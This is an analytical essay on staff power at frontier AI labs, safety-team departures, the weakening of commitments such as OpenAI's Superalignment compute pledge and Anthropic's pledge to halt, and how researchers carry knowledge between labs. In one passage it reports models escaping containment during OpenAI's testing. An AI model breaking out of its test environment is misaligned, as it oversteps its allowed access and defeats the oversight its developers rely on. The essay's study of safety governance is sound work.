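OpenAI's staff got Altman back in five days, yet eight years of campaigning have produced few lasting limits on what labs do. The usual explanation for the difference is money. For most of OpenAI's staff in 2023, bringing Altman back fit both their principles and their financial interests. Employees who demand a slower release are usually asking for something that would make their own shares less valuable. When DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised salaries and stock awards to keep them and their staff, and they stayed.

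Pay doesn't explain why the 2026 letter on military use failed, though. One Pentagon contract would hardly have affected Google's share price, so the signers had little to lose financially if the company refused it. The Maven protesters were in much the same position and won. High pay better explains why so few people go beyond signing letters. Resigning over the contract would have cost a researcher her unvested equity, and Google could be fairly sure that most signers wouldn't resign.

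Staff's power also depends on where else they can work. A researcher who wants slower progress has nothing like the offer Microsoft made in 2023, because every leading lab is racing. Coxon, for example, was leaving the company with the strongest reputation for caution. But researchers who objected to military use could go to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. A few hundred Google researchers could have threatened to do so. No such threat emerged, so the lack of a better employer can't be the main reason that campaign failed.

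Disagreement among staff is a more convincing explanation when the demand concerns the pace of research. "Bring back Altman" was a simple demand that people could support for different reasons. The signers of Pacing the Frontier disagreed about whether there was an immediate problem. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned attempt at pacing could do more harm than good.

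The workers could all sign because the statement asked only for the ability to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A petition that named a date or a level of capability would probably have lost much of its support. But without either, there is no specific limit that anyone could show a lab had broken.

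Labs can also replace some of the people who object. Google fired 50 protesters and carried on. But it would struggle to replace several hundred leading researchers, and Steinhorn reported that DeepMind is so worried about attrition that it has had no layoffs in years. Replacing staff can defeat a small campaign, but it doesn't explain why large numbers of scarce researchers have been unwilling to use their bargaining power.

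OpenAI's staff had the executives and the largest investor on their side, but staff who want to enforce a safety limit usually have to oppose their own executives, who decide on pay, promotions and projects. Many researchers also joined because they admire those executives. One DeepMind organiser told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic were especially devoted to Amodei. The organiser isn't a neutral source on a workforce that hasn't unionised, but such loyalty would make it harder to organise a campaign against him.

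A safety limit also takes longer to enforce. The board could meet the staff's main demand with a single public act, reinstating Altman. A lab has to keep a safety limit month after month, and staff would have to notice a breach and be ready to threaten to leave again. Google weakened its principles in 2025, seven years after the Maven protest, and many of the protesters had presumably left or moved on to other concerns by then.

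These obstacles are smaller when staff demand something specific and easy to check that the lab can grant with little sacrifice. Permanent access for outside evaluators meets all three conditions. A year without training new models is specific and perhaps easy to check, but it would be a bigger sacrifice. Similarly, Lovely thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but he doesn't expect them to stop those employers from trying to automate human work.

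### What happens when AI does more of the research

Lovely also argues that researchers should use their power soon because it's close to its peak. The labs want to automate AI research, and if they succeed, they can replace their scarcest and most expensive workers with computer chips. The DeepMind organisers gave Steinhorn the same reason for forming a union now.

Researchers' accounts suggest that the change is well under way. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote when he signed Pacing the Frontier that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud said he no longer wrote code and instead gave Claude high-level instructions. Axios reported that by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

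If AI does 80% of the work, researchers don't necessarily lose 80% of their bargaining power. Suppose training a new model takes 1,000 days of human work, and AI takes over 800 of them. The people who do the other 200 days of work can still stop the project if nobody can replace them. Each of them may even matter more than before, because one person now directs work that used to need a team. Their power would last until AI could do the remaining tasks too, and it might then disappear quite suddenly.

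Fifty people are also easier to organise than a thousand. They probably know one another, and they can find out privately who would really leave. But a lab could afford to pay fifty people a lot to stay. At $100 million each, this would cost $5 billion, a fifth of what Microsoft expected to pay for OpenAI's whole team in 2023. The lab could also choose people for those jobs partly because they were unlikely to object.

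Employees who can be replaced can still be useful witnesses. Anthropic could replace Coxon, but people listened to him because he had worked inside two leading labs. That kind of influence could survive automation, but a lab with fewer employees would have fewer potential witnesses to a broken promise, which would make outside evaluators more important.

Automation would also protect boards from staff threats to quit. If AI could have continued the research in 2023, OpenAI's directors could have let Altman's supporters leave and kept the lab going under another chief executive. Depending less on staff would make it easier for a board to enforce a safety commitment, but also for a chief executive to break one.

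## What happens to a commitment when the people responsible for it leave?

Departures can affect a safety commitment even when nobody uses them as a threat. Someone inside the lab has to ask for the money it promised to safety research, or insist on a pause that most colleagues would rather skip. Many of the people who did this at OpenAI and Anthropic have left since 2023, and several promises have weakened or disappeared. The dates often suggest that these people left because the promises had failed, rather than the other way around.

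### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

OpenAI didn't publish the total or a timetable, so outsiders couldn't check whether the team was getting its share. The team's share of OpenAI's computing power would also have shrunk as the company bought more computers. Suppose OpenAI had secured enough computing power for 100 large experiments. The team would have been due 20 of them over four years, or an average of five a year. If OpenAI could run 500 a year by 2025, those five would have been 1% of its research.

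Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, ten months into the team's planned four years, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). According to the newsletter Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

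Some of the team's members moved to other groups where they could do similar work, so closing the team didn't end the research. But the closure left nobody with a claim to the 20%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave the best-known figure for the wider losses. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 were left that August. He attributed the drop to "people sort of individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

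Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he gave his estimate, though he still had friends on the safety staff. The estimate also left out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. It is now more than two years old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count since. A new count would be hard to make because OpenAI has spread safety work across several teams since then.

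### Closed teams and a framework that lasted

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other departments. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for the technology, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. His team had no measurable promise like the 20% pledge, but OpenAI lost a group whose job was to tell the company when it was unprepared.

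In February 2026 OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment. Its leader, Josh Achiam, stayed on as "chief futurist" until he resigned in July. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, followed four days later. Mark Chen, who runs OpenAI's research, said the company was training and releasing models much faster, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". Gizmodo found no direct evidence that Heidecke had left because OpenAI was cutting back its safety checks.

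OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has held up better than these teams, even though its leaders kept changing. Aleksander Madry led the Preparedness team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down around March 2025 and became what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change publicly. It then put decisions about the framework under a Safety Advisory Group of employees, whose chair serves for a year.

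A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, his successors may have taken over his title but not his influence.

OpenAI published a new version of the framework in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, was "overall happy" to see it but noticed that it no longer included the company's promise to test versions of its models given extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. Candela's change of job is a poor explanation for the omission, because a spokesperson said he had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new version.

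That same week OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. At a 2024 summit in Seoul it had committed to publishing safety results when it launched frontier models, but the company said that GPT-4.1 was not one. Even insiders could find it hard to tell who was responsible for that kind of decision. Another former employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

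David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned around the start of October 2026 and gave his reasons in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quoted his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to contain its own models during testing. He wanted labs to plan slowly and build in layers of backup so that one person's mistake couldn't lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its test systems, using more outside testers and monitoring its models more closely. This reply doesn't really contradict Robinson's complaint, which was mainly about the company's habits.

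In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of its latest Astra model because the model had failed the company's safety tests. Most of the people who had led safety work there in 2023 had left or changed jobs by then. This is the clearest case of an OpenAI safety practice outlasting the people who set it up, although managers might have held the model back anyway, given the break-in at Hugging Face that summer and the public alarm after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

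### Anthropic's pledge to halt

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and came to lead its safeguards research team. He resigned on 9 February 2026, warning in a public letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He wanted work that better reflected his values, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. NDTV reported that some commentators inferred Anthropic had compromised on safety, but Sharma didn't accuse the company of breaking a particular commitment.

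Fifteen days later, Anthropic removed the best-known promise in its safety framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the framework as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It also said that Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", its next tier of protection against theft, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed that protection.

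Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the general pledge with recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay only in the two situations that depend on its competitors.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. American politics had turned against regulation, and the strictest protections were probably beyond any single company. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, also pointed to competition, saying in an interview quoted by Futurism that a halt to training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

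The fullest defence of the rewrite came from Holden Karnofsky, who led it and had helped devise this kind of framework in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argued that the pledge had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had reached the next level, it might have to stop for years, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model hadn't. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

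This is a serious argument, because a framework is useless if nobody measures the risk honestly. But the pressure also shows that the pledge was about to require Anthropic to give something up. Any promise to stop will tempt people to conclude that it isn't yet time to stop. Removing the promise is one way to deal with that temptation, but the company could instead have had someone with less at stake measure the risk.

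Two researchers at GovAI disliked the change at first but came to think it was better to admit the limits than to leave in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They pointed out that earlier versions had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards.

Many outsiders had thought the pledge was firmer than that, partly because of what employees told them. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic staff had assured him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many close observers concluded the company had broken its word. Some of the pledge's apparent strength had come from conversations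 with employees, which did not bind anyone once the people in charge had changed their minds.

### Which came first?

A departure might weaken a commitment, or people might leave because a commitment has weakened. Commercial pressure could also cause both, so the two would tend to happen close together even if neither caused the other. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations.

| Commitment or team | What happened to the people | What happened to the commitment | Order |
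|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for Superalignment | Both leaders left in May 2024 | Reportedly never delivered; team closed in May 2024 | Shortfall, then departures, then closure |
| AGI Readiness team | Brundage left in October 2024 | Team closed that month | Nearly simultaneous |
| OpenAI's tests of specially trained models | Candela changed jobs around March 2025 | Dropped in April 2025 | He had helped prepare the new version |
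| Mission Alignment team | Achiam left in July 2026 | Team closed in February 2026 | Closure, then departure |
| Anthropic's pledge to halt | Sharma left on 9 February 2026 | Dropped on 24 February 2026 | Work on the change began a year earlier |
| Anthropic's defences against weapons misuse | Sharma left on 9 February 2026 | Kept | No weakening followed |

Sharma's departure almost certainly didn't cause Anthropic to drop its pledge. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before Sharma left, and described the process as long and laborious. The chief executive and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

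Although Sharma resigned before the change, he may have left partly because of it. He didn't give that as a reason, but he could have known what was coming, because Karnofsky collected comments on drafts before publication and employees argued about the change among themselves.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* linked the change to threats from the Pentagon, which was then pressing Anthropic to accept military uses the company had ruled out. The threats came too late to explain a project already under way for a year. They might have affected when Anthropic published the result, but Karnofsky wrote that he had wanted to finish much sooner.

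A better test of whether departures weaken commitments is to look at the promises closest to the work of the person who left. Sharma's team worked on safeguards against misuse, and the new version retains the promise closest to that work, committing Anthropic to keep its weapons filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". But Anthropic dropped the pledge to halt even though Karnofsky, Kaplan and Dario Amodei were all still at the company.

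Anthropic had loosened the framework before, while the people who ran it were still there. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for each new level before it had models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, and it put those protections into use the same month. Anthropic explained that theft by a few employees would add little to the dangers in question. That may be true, but the conclusion was convenient for Anthropic because the standard was about to apply.

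Anthropic's pledge to halt had also outlasted a change in who was responsible for it. In October 2024 the company put someone new in charge of enforcing the framework, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) announced a more flexible version that still included the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which remained in place for another 16 months.

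There is more evidence that company decisions drive people out. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). A month earlier, the researcher Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI over its move into advertising and explained why in The New York Times (ABC15, *AI safety shake-up*). In both cases the company had acted first. Achiam's team closed five months before he left, although he may have had other reasons for going.

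In the Superalignment case, OpenAI's neglect of its commitment seems to have contributed to the leaders' departures, which then made the commitment easier to end. OpenAI failed to deliver the promised computing power while Leike was still there to ask for it, so his absence can't explain the shortfall. But the company closed the team only after its leaders had left, and it could have appointed new ones if it had still wanted to keep the promise. Sutskever had another reason to leave, since he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier.

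Commercial pressure probably explains much of the rest. Tech Brew (2026) made this argument about a cluster of exits that February, while noting that turnover at big technology firms is normal. In defending their companies, Kaplan said that competitors were "blazing ahead" and Chen said that release cycles had shortened. Robinson, criticising his own company, said that OpenAI was sprinting between launches. Their agreement about the pressure is more convincing than any one account would be, because they disagree about how well the labs have behaved.

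These cases can't show how often departures weaken commitments. Researchers who resign quietly attract little attention, and so do new managers who keep an existing promise. Public resignations and broken pledges are much easier to find, which probably makes the link between them look stronger than it is.

### How a commitment can outlast its keepers

Karnofsky wrote that safety frameworks have most of their effect through people inside a company who take them seriously. In his account of Anthropic's filters, engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partner companies applied the same rules. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments to coordinate this work. If the officer left and nobody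 took over the meetings, the filters could get worse without anyone deciding to weaken them.

Anthropic's new framework may depend more on the people responsible for it than the old one did. It relies heavily on a public list of safety goals, which the company calls "not hard commitments". Karnofsky expects staff to pursue them because failure would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. That could work well if managers care about the goals, but managers who didn't care would not mark staff down for missing them.

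A written trigger reduces this dependence by setting out in advance when a safeguard applies. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to consider full testing once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully tested, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in method. If the testers couldn't show that a model was safely below a danger level, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it.

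This default also helps when people leave. If half the testers resign, a lab that must show its model is below the danger level will struggle to do so, and the stricter safeguards will apply. If the lab had to act only on proof of danger, the remaining testers would find less of it, and the model would be easier to release. Anthropic's default worked as intended in May 2025, when the company turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out the risk.

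But many triggers still require judgement. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". People who know what a threshold was meant to catch can tell whether a rewrite clarifies or loosens it, but a newcomer may not be able to. Former employees can help, as Adler did when he spotted the promise missing from OpenAI's framework after he had left the company.

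Naming a deputy makes a second person responsible for a commitment. When Heidecke left OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, took over his teams, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. OpenAI also rotates the chair of its Safety Advisory Group every year, which should leave several people who know the job, though no chair will serve long enough to see through a promise that takes years. Anthropic promises to keep the post of Responsible Scaling Officer filled but doesn't promise a deputy. Its staff can, however, report suspected breaches to an executive outside the officer's control, and at least one director must be able to receive complaints about the officer.

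Deputies help less if the same event would drive them all out. Suppose three people understand a commitment and each has a 40% chance of leaving within a year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all three is about 6%. Now suppose a crisis that makes all three resign has a 20% chance of happening, and that without one each has a 25% chance of leaving independently. Each person's risk of leaving is still 40%, but the chance of losing all three is now 21%. Sutskever and Leike left in the same month, so having two leaders did little to protect the Superalignment team. A deputy from another department, with a different manager and different loyalties, would be a better safeguard than a close colleague.

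An outside audit doesn't depend on which employees stay. About once a year, Anthropic must hire an outsider to check whether it followed the framework's main procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that a risk report came out on time without judging whether the risk was acceptable. Outside expert review of the reasoning is required only in limited circumstances, such as when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly one.

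Even a procedural audit would work well for resource pledges. An auditor with access to OpenAI's computing records could have compared what the Superalignment team received with what the company had promised. GovAI's researchers suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, which would give an auditor a number to check. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that ASL-3 security would need 5% to 10% of its employees, but it presented the figure as an expectation rather than a commitment.

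Publishing a detailed account of existing safeguards can have a similar effect. After Anthropic described its protections in a 2025 report, Karnofsky noticed that colleagues who wanted to change a protection often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged people from loosening protections carelessly, and it didn't depend on the report's original writers being present.

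Outside enforcement can help a safety commitment outlast the people responsible for it, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shows. The committee could only make recommendations when OpenAI created it in May 2024, and five of its members were senior technical staff. By April 2025, three of those five had left the company or changed roles. The committee survived, and its power to halt a release now rests partly on OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general, whose authority doesn't depend on who works at the company.

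None of these measures would have preserved Anthropic's pledge to halt, because the people with authority over the framework chose to remove it. A trigger has no effect once the company deletes it, and an auditor checks compliance only with the text in force. Protecting a commitment from the people who control it requires limits on how they can change it. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the Trust, but the company need not publish a new version until the day it takes effect. A rule requiring 90 days' public notice before the company weakens a commitment would still let it correct mistakes, which was Karnofsky's main concern, and would give trustees, employees and former employees time to object before the change took effect.

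## What knowledge and working habits do researchers carry to other labs?

A researcher who joins a rival lab brings her working habits and what she remembers from her old lab, but not its code or safety framework. These habits and memories could make the rival more capable, more careful or both.

### What leaves with a researcher

A lab can protect its documents fairly well, including its code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns during training). It owns them, can record who copies them, and can sue anyone who takes them.

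Remembered results are harder to protect. Someone who has spent two years training models knows roughly which mixture of data worked best and which promising ideas failed. Labs rarely publish their failures, so a rival may have no other way to learn about them. Suppose the rival is considering ten ways to make training more efficient, and each takes two weeks and $5 million to test. A recruit who remembers that six of them failed can save it $30 million, and 12 weeks if it would have run the tests one after another. She can do this without revealing anything about her old lab's methods, just by suggesting that the rival try something else.

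The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that property rights can only partly stop information from spreading when staff change firms, because it is very difficult to define one item of information and distinguish it from similar ones (quoted in Singh and Agrawal, 2010, *Recruiting for Ideas*).

Tacit knowledge is harder still to pin down, because the researcher may not be able to put it into words. When the error rate jumps during a training run, an experienced engineer may sense whether to restart the run or leave it alone. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, argued that people gain such knowledge only through experience, so a firm that wants it has to train people or hire those who already have it. They added that the firm must already know enough about the field to use what a recruit brings. The leading AI labs all meet that requirement,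 though it might hold back a newcomer.

### What patents show about engineers who move

Much of the evidence on job mobility and knowledge comes from patents. A patent normally lists its inventors, the company that owns it and the earlier inventions it builds on, so economists can follow an engineer from one company to another and check whether her new employer starts citing her old employer's patents.

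Almeida and Kogut (1999) combined citations of important semiconductor patents with the career histories of major patent holders. They found that inventors drew unusually heavily on the work of nearby firms only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that engineers moving between local firms helped explain this. But Silicon Valley's firms also shared universities, suppliers and investors, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the moves.

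Whether knowledge spreads also depends on its type. Almeida's thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, found that knowledge about chip design spread locally but knowledge about chip manufacturing did not. Some of what AI researchers know, such as how to work around the quirks of one lab's computing cluster, may also be of little use at other labs.

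Song, Almeida and Wu searched semiconductor patents from 1975 to 1995 and found 28 engineers who had worked first for American firms and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. These engineers filed 72 patents before moving and 82 afterwards. The study compared the patents the engineers cited after moving with similar patents from the same period that they did not cite. The engineers drew on their former employers' work more than chance would predict.

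The sample of 28 people is small, but they moved during a period when the number of American semiconductor patents Korean firms received each year rose from none in 1983 to 386 in 1997, more than twice as many as German firms received. Song and colleagues also interviewed people in both countries and concluded that returning engineers had played a significant part in catching up.

Hiring doesn't always transfer much knowledge. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. They found that transfer was more likely when the new employer relied less on its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's existing knowledge, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core business. OpenAI and Anthropic already know many of the same things, so either may learn fairly little about training models from one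 more hire from the other. A lab with hardly any safety researchers could learn much more from hiring one.

Companies tend to hire people whose work already interests them, so they might have cited a recruit's old patents more often even if she had never joined. To account for this problem, which affected much of the earlier research, Singh and Agrawal measured how much more the new employer cited those patents after the move than before it, and subtracted the change for comparable patents. On average, hiring an inventor raised the firm's use of her earlier ideas, measured by citations, by about 202%, from about 1.4 to about 4 citations a year for every 100 patents.

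Almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own work, and her share stayed high for years. Inventors who had not collaborated with her accounted for only about a third. Much of the company's apparent learning was therefore the recruit continuing her earlier work. If she leaves again, the company may lose a good part of that work.

Patents are only a rough guide to AI research. Labs keep many of their best training methods secret instead of patenting them, and they don't patent failed experiments. Patent citations also miss most tacit knowledge, and some come from patent examiners rather than inventors. A semiconductor company could profit from an idea for years, whereas an AI method may be out of date within months. The studies give good reason to expect knowledge to move with researchers, but their percentages don't apply to AI labs.

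### How quickly AI methods spread

AI methods sometimes spread quickly without anyone changing jobs. In 2017 eight researchers working at Google published a paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI used the published design to build its first GPT model the following year, before any of the eight had joined OpenAI.

OpenAI was more secretive about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When it released the first one in September 2024, it published charts showing the benefits of longer thinking but didn't explain how to train such a model. The main idea still reached three rivals within about five months. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a competitive model and its training method in January 2025, and Anthropic released its own version in February.

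Hiring is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's success, because its researchers had mostly trained in China and were not recruited from OpenAI. Knowing that OpenAI's approach worked probably helped a lot. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's, which would be another way to learn from a rival without hiring anyone. Google and Anthropic employed people who had worked at OpenAI but also had their own research under way, so outsiders can't tell how much the recruits contributed.

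Published papers may now carry less knowledge between labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. If rivals can read less of a lab's research, they have more reason to hire the people who did it.

Secrecy can also encourage those people to leave. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, told Nolan that departures from DeepMind had coincided with its tighter publication rules. His researchers thought the rules might have made the lab less appealing to scientists. The timing doesn't show that the rules drove people out, because Google was also pushing DeepMind to work on products then and competitors were offering high pay. But a lab that restricts publication to protect its lead may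 lose some of that lead if frustrated researchers join rivals.

### Pausing with a lead that leaks

A lab that is ahead can pause to work on safety before its rivals catch up. The pause can last longer if the rivals have to discover everything for themselves.

Let L be the lead, in months. Let k be the extra progress that rivals make because of what recruits tell them, as a fraction of their normal progress. If the leading lab stops advancing, its rivals draw level after

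T = L / (1 + k)

A lab with a six-month lead and no leakage can pause for six months of safety work before its rivals catch up. If recruits from the lab help those rivals move 50% faster (k = 0.5), it can pause for only four months, because each month of pausing uses up a month and a half of its lead. After a three-month pause, the lab would be three months ahead without leakage but only six weeks ahead with it.

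In practice, k would change during the pause. Recruits know only what their old lab knew when they left, so they can help a rival catch up with that lab but not overtake it. A paused lab also makes fewer discoveries for departing researchers to take with them. But researchers who joined to train the most capable models might leave sooner if the lab stopped training them. Giving these researchers interesting safety work would help keep some of them.

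A lead is also worth less commercially if the knowledge behind it leaks to rivals, so in theory labs should be less eager to rush for one. That effect seems weak at best, because labs have kept racing even though their methods spread within months. Even stopping every move between labs would not reduce k to zero, because rivals could still learn from published papers and from using the products.

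### Safety methods travel too

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published one of the most successful safety techniques, a way to train AI from human preferences. People compare pairs of results and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce results that the second model predicts people would choose. Three of the six researchers, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jan Leike, later worked at Anthropic.

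By 2022 both OpenAI and Anthropic were using the method to make language models more helpful and less harmful. It also made the models much easier to sell, because they followed instructions better. ChatGPT depended on it. The researchers had developed the method partly as a step towards controlling more powerful AI, but its spread helped start the commercial race that many of them now worry about.

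Leike's career shows how one researcher can carry a line of work from lab to lab. He moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021, where he helped apply the human preference method to language models and later co-led the Superalignment team. He resigned in May 2024, joined Anthropic within two weeks, and started a team on much the same problems, including how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do. He also contributed to Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for weapons-related content.

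Leike's move from OpenAI gave Anthropic an experienced leader. He continued much of the work himself, as the inventors in Singh and Agrawal's study did. OpenAI kept the papers and some of his colleagues, but it no longer had him to argue for more computing power.

Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and later built up a team in that field at Google DeepMind. In 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of tools for examining some of Google's models. Anthropic still had a large interpretability group, so the field gained a second strong team without losing the first. DeepMind might well have taken up the subject without hiring Nanda, since Anthropic had published a lot of its research and he had taught many outsiders, but it would probably have taken longer to build as good a team.

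Some researchers take their experience to organizations that check on labs. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI on debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. He continued that work at DeepMind and then went to lead research at the British government's AI Security Institute. Someone in that position can use what they learned at two labs to test other labs' models as well.

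A background in safety doesn't determine what someone will work on next. Lilian Weng ran OpenAI's safety systems team before she left to co-found Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026 she left that company too, and The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She may bring useful caution to that job. But many people who worry about safety consider that work the most dangerous kind of research, and her experience will presumably make OpenAI better at it.

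### What OpenAI's leavers took to Anthropic

Anthropic's founding is the largest example of people taking both technical knowledge and concerns about safety out of a lab. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with colleagues early the next year. One of them, Tom Brown, had been the lead author on the paper describing GPT-3, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had helped establish scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. Christopher Olah had led work on interpretability, and Jack Clark had run policy.

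Anthropic's founders probably knew more about the methods of their main competitor, OpenAI, than almost any other founding team has known about a rival's. They also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to build AI safely, and they left rather than stay and argue for change, which Hirschman would call choosing "exit" over "voice". Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who share a different vision should go and pursue it.

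Anthropic's founders chose a different structure from OpenAI's. Their company was a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit controlling it, and it later set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But they kept OpenAI's belief that a safety-minded lab should build the most capable models itself, and its habit of raising huge sums to do so. Anthropic had a working version of its Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it then, partly to avoid speeding up the race between labs. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

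In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (2002), the sociologist Damon Phillips studied a similar process among lawyers, tracing all 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. In 137 of them, at least one founder had recently worked at another local firm. He argued that these founders took clients and contacts with them, along with routines such as how to divide up work, set pay and settle disputes.

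Phillips tested this by looking at which firms survived. Among the 137, those founded by a named partner of the old firm failed at less than half the rate of those founded by junior lawyers, who would have had less to bring. But if the old firm had recently failed, the new one was more than twice as likely to fail in any given year. Phillips concluded that founders may carry routines over whether or not those routines are useful.

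A firm was also more likely to close after one of its senior lawyers left to start a competitor, especially if the two firms did similar work. Phillips found no evidence that failing firms produced more founders, as would be expected if lawyers were simply leaving firms already in trouble.

He inferred the routines from survival rates and never observed them directly. He also had no reliable data on clients, who may have mattered more than working habits. Law firms are also small, and none in his study had more than 500 lawyers. But the idea that founders copy what they know fits Anthropic well. Its founders rejected some of OpenAI's decisions but kept the basic plan, including the part that made Anthropic a competitor. The idea also suggests that the habits a lab has when people leave to start new ones could matter for a long time. Former OpenAI leaders also started Safe Superintelligence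 and Thinking Machines.

Phillips studied only founders, who can set the rules from the first day. Someone who joins a lab with thousands of employees has much less control over how it works, so his results probably overstate what an ordinary recruit could change.

### How other labs came to publish safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and most of its large competitors had one within 18 months.

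| Lab | First framework | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | The evaluation group METR was developing the idea and had advised Anthropic |
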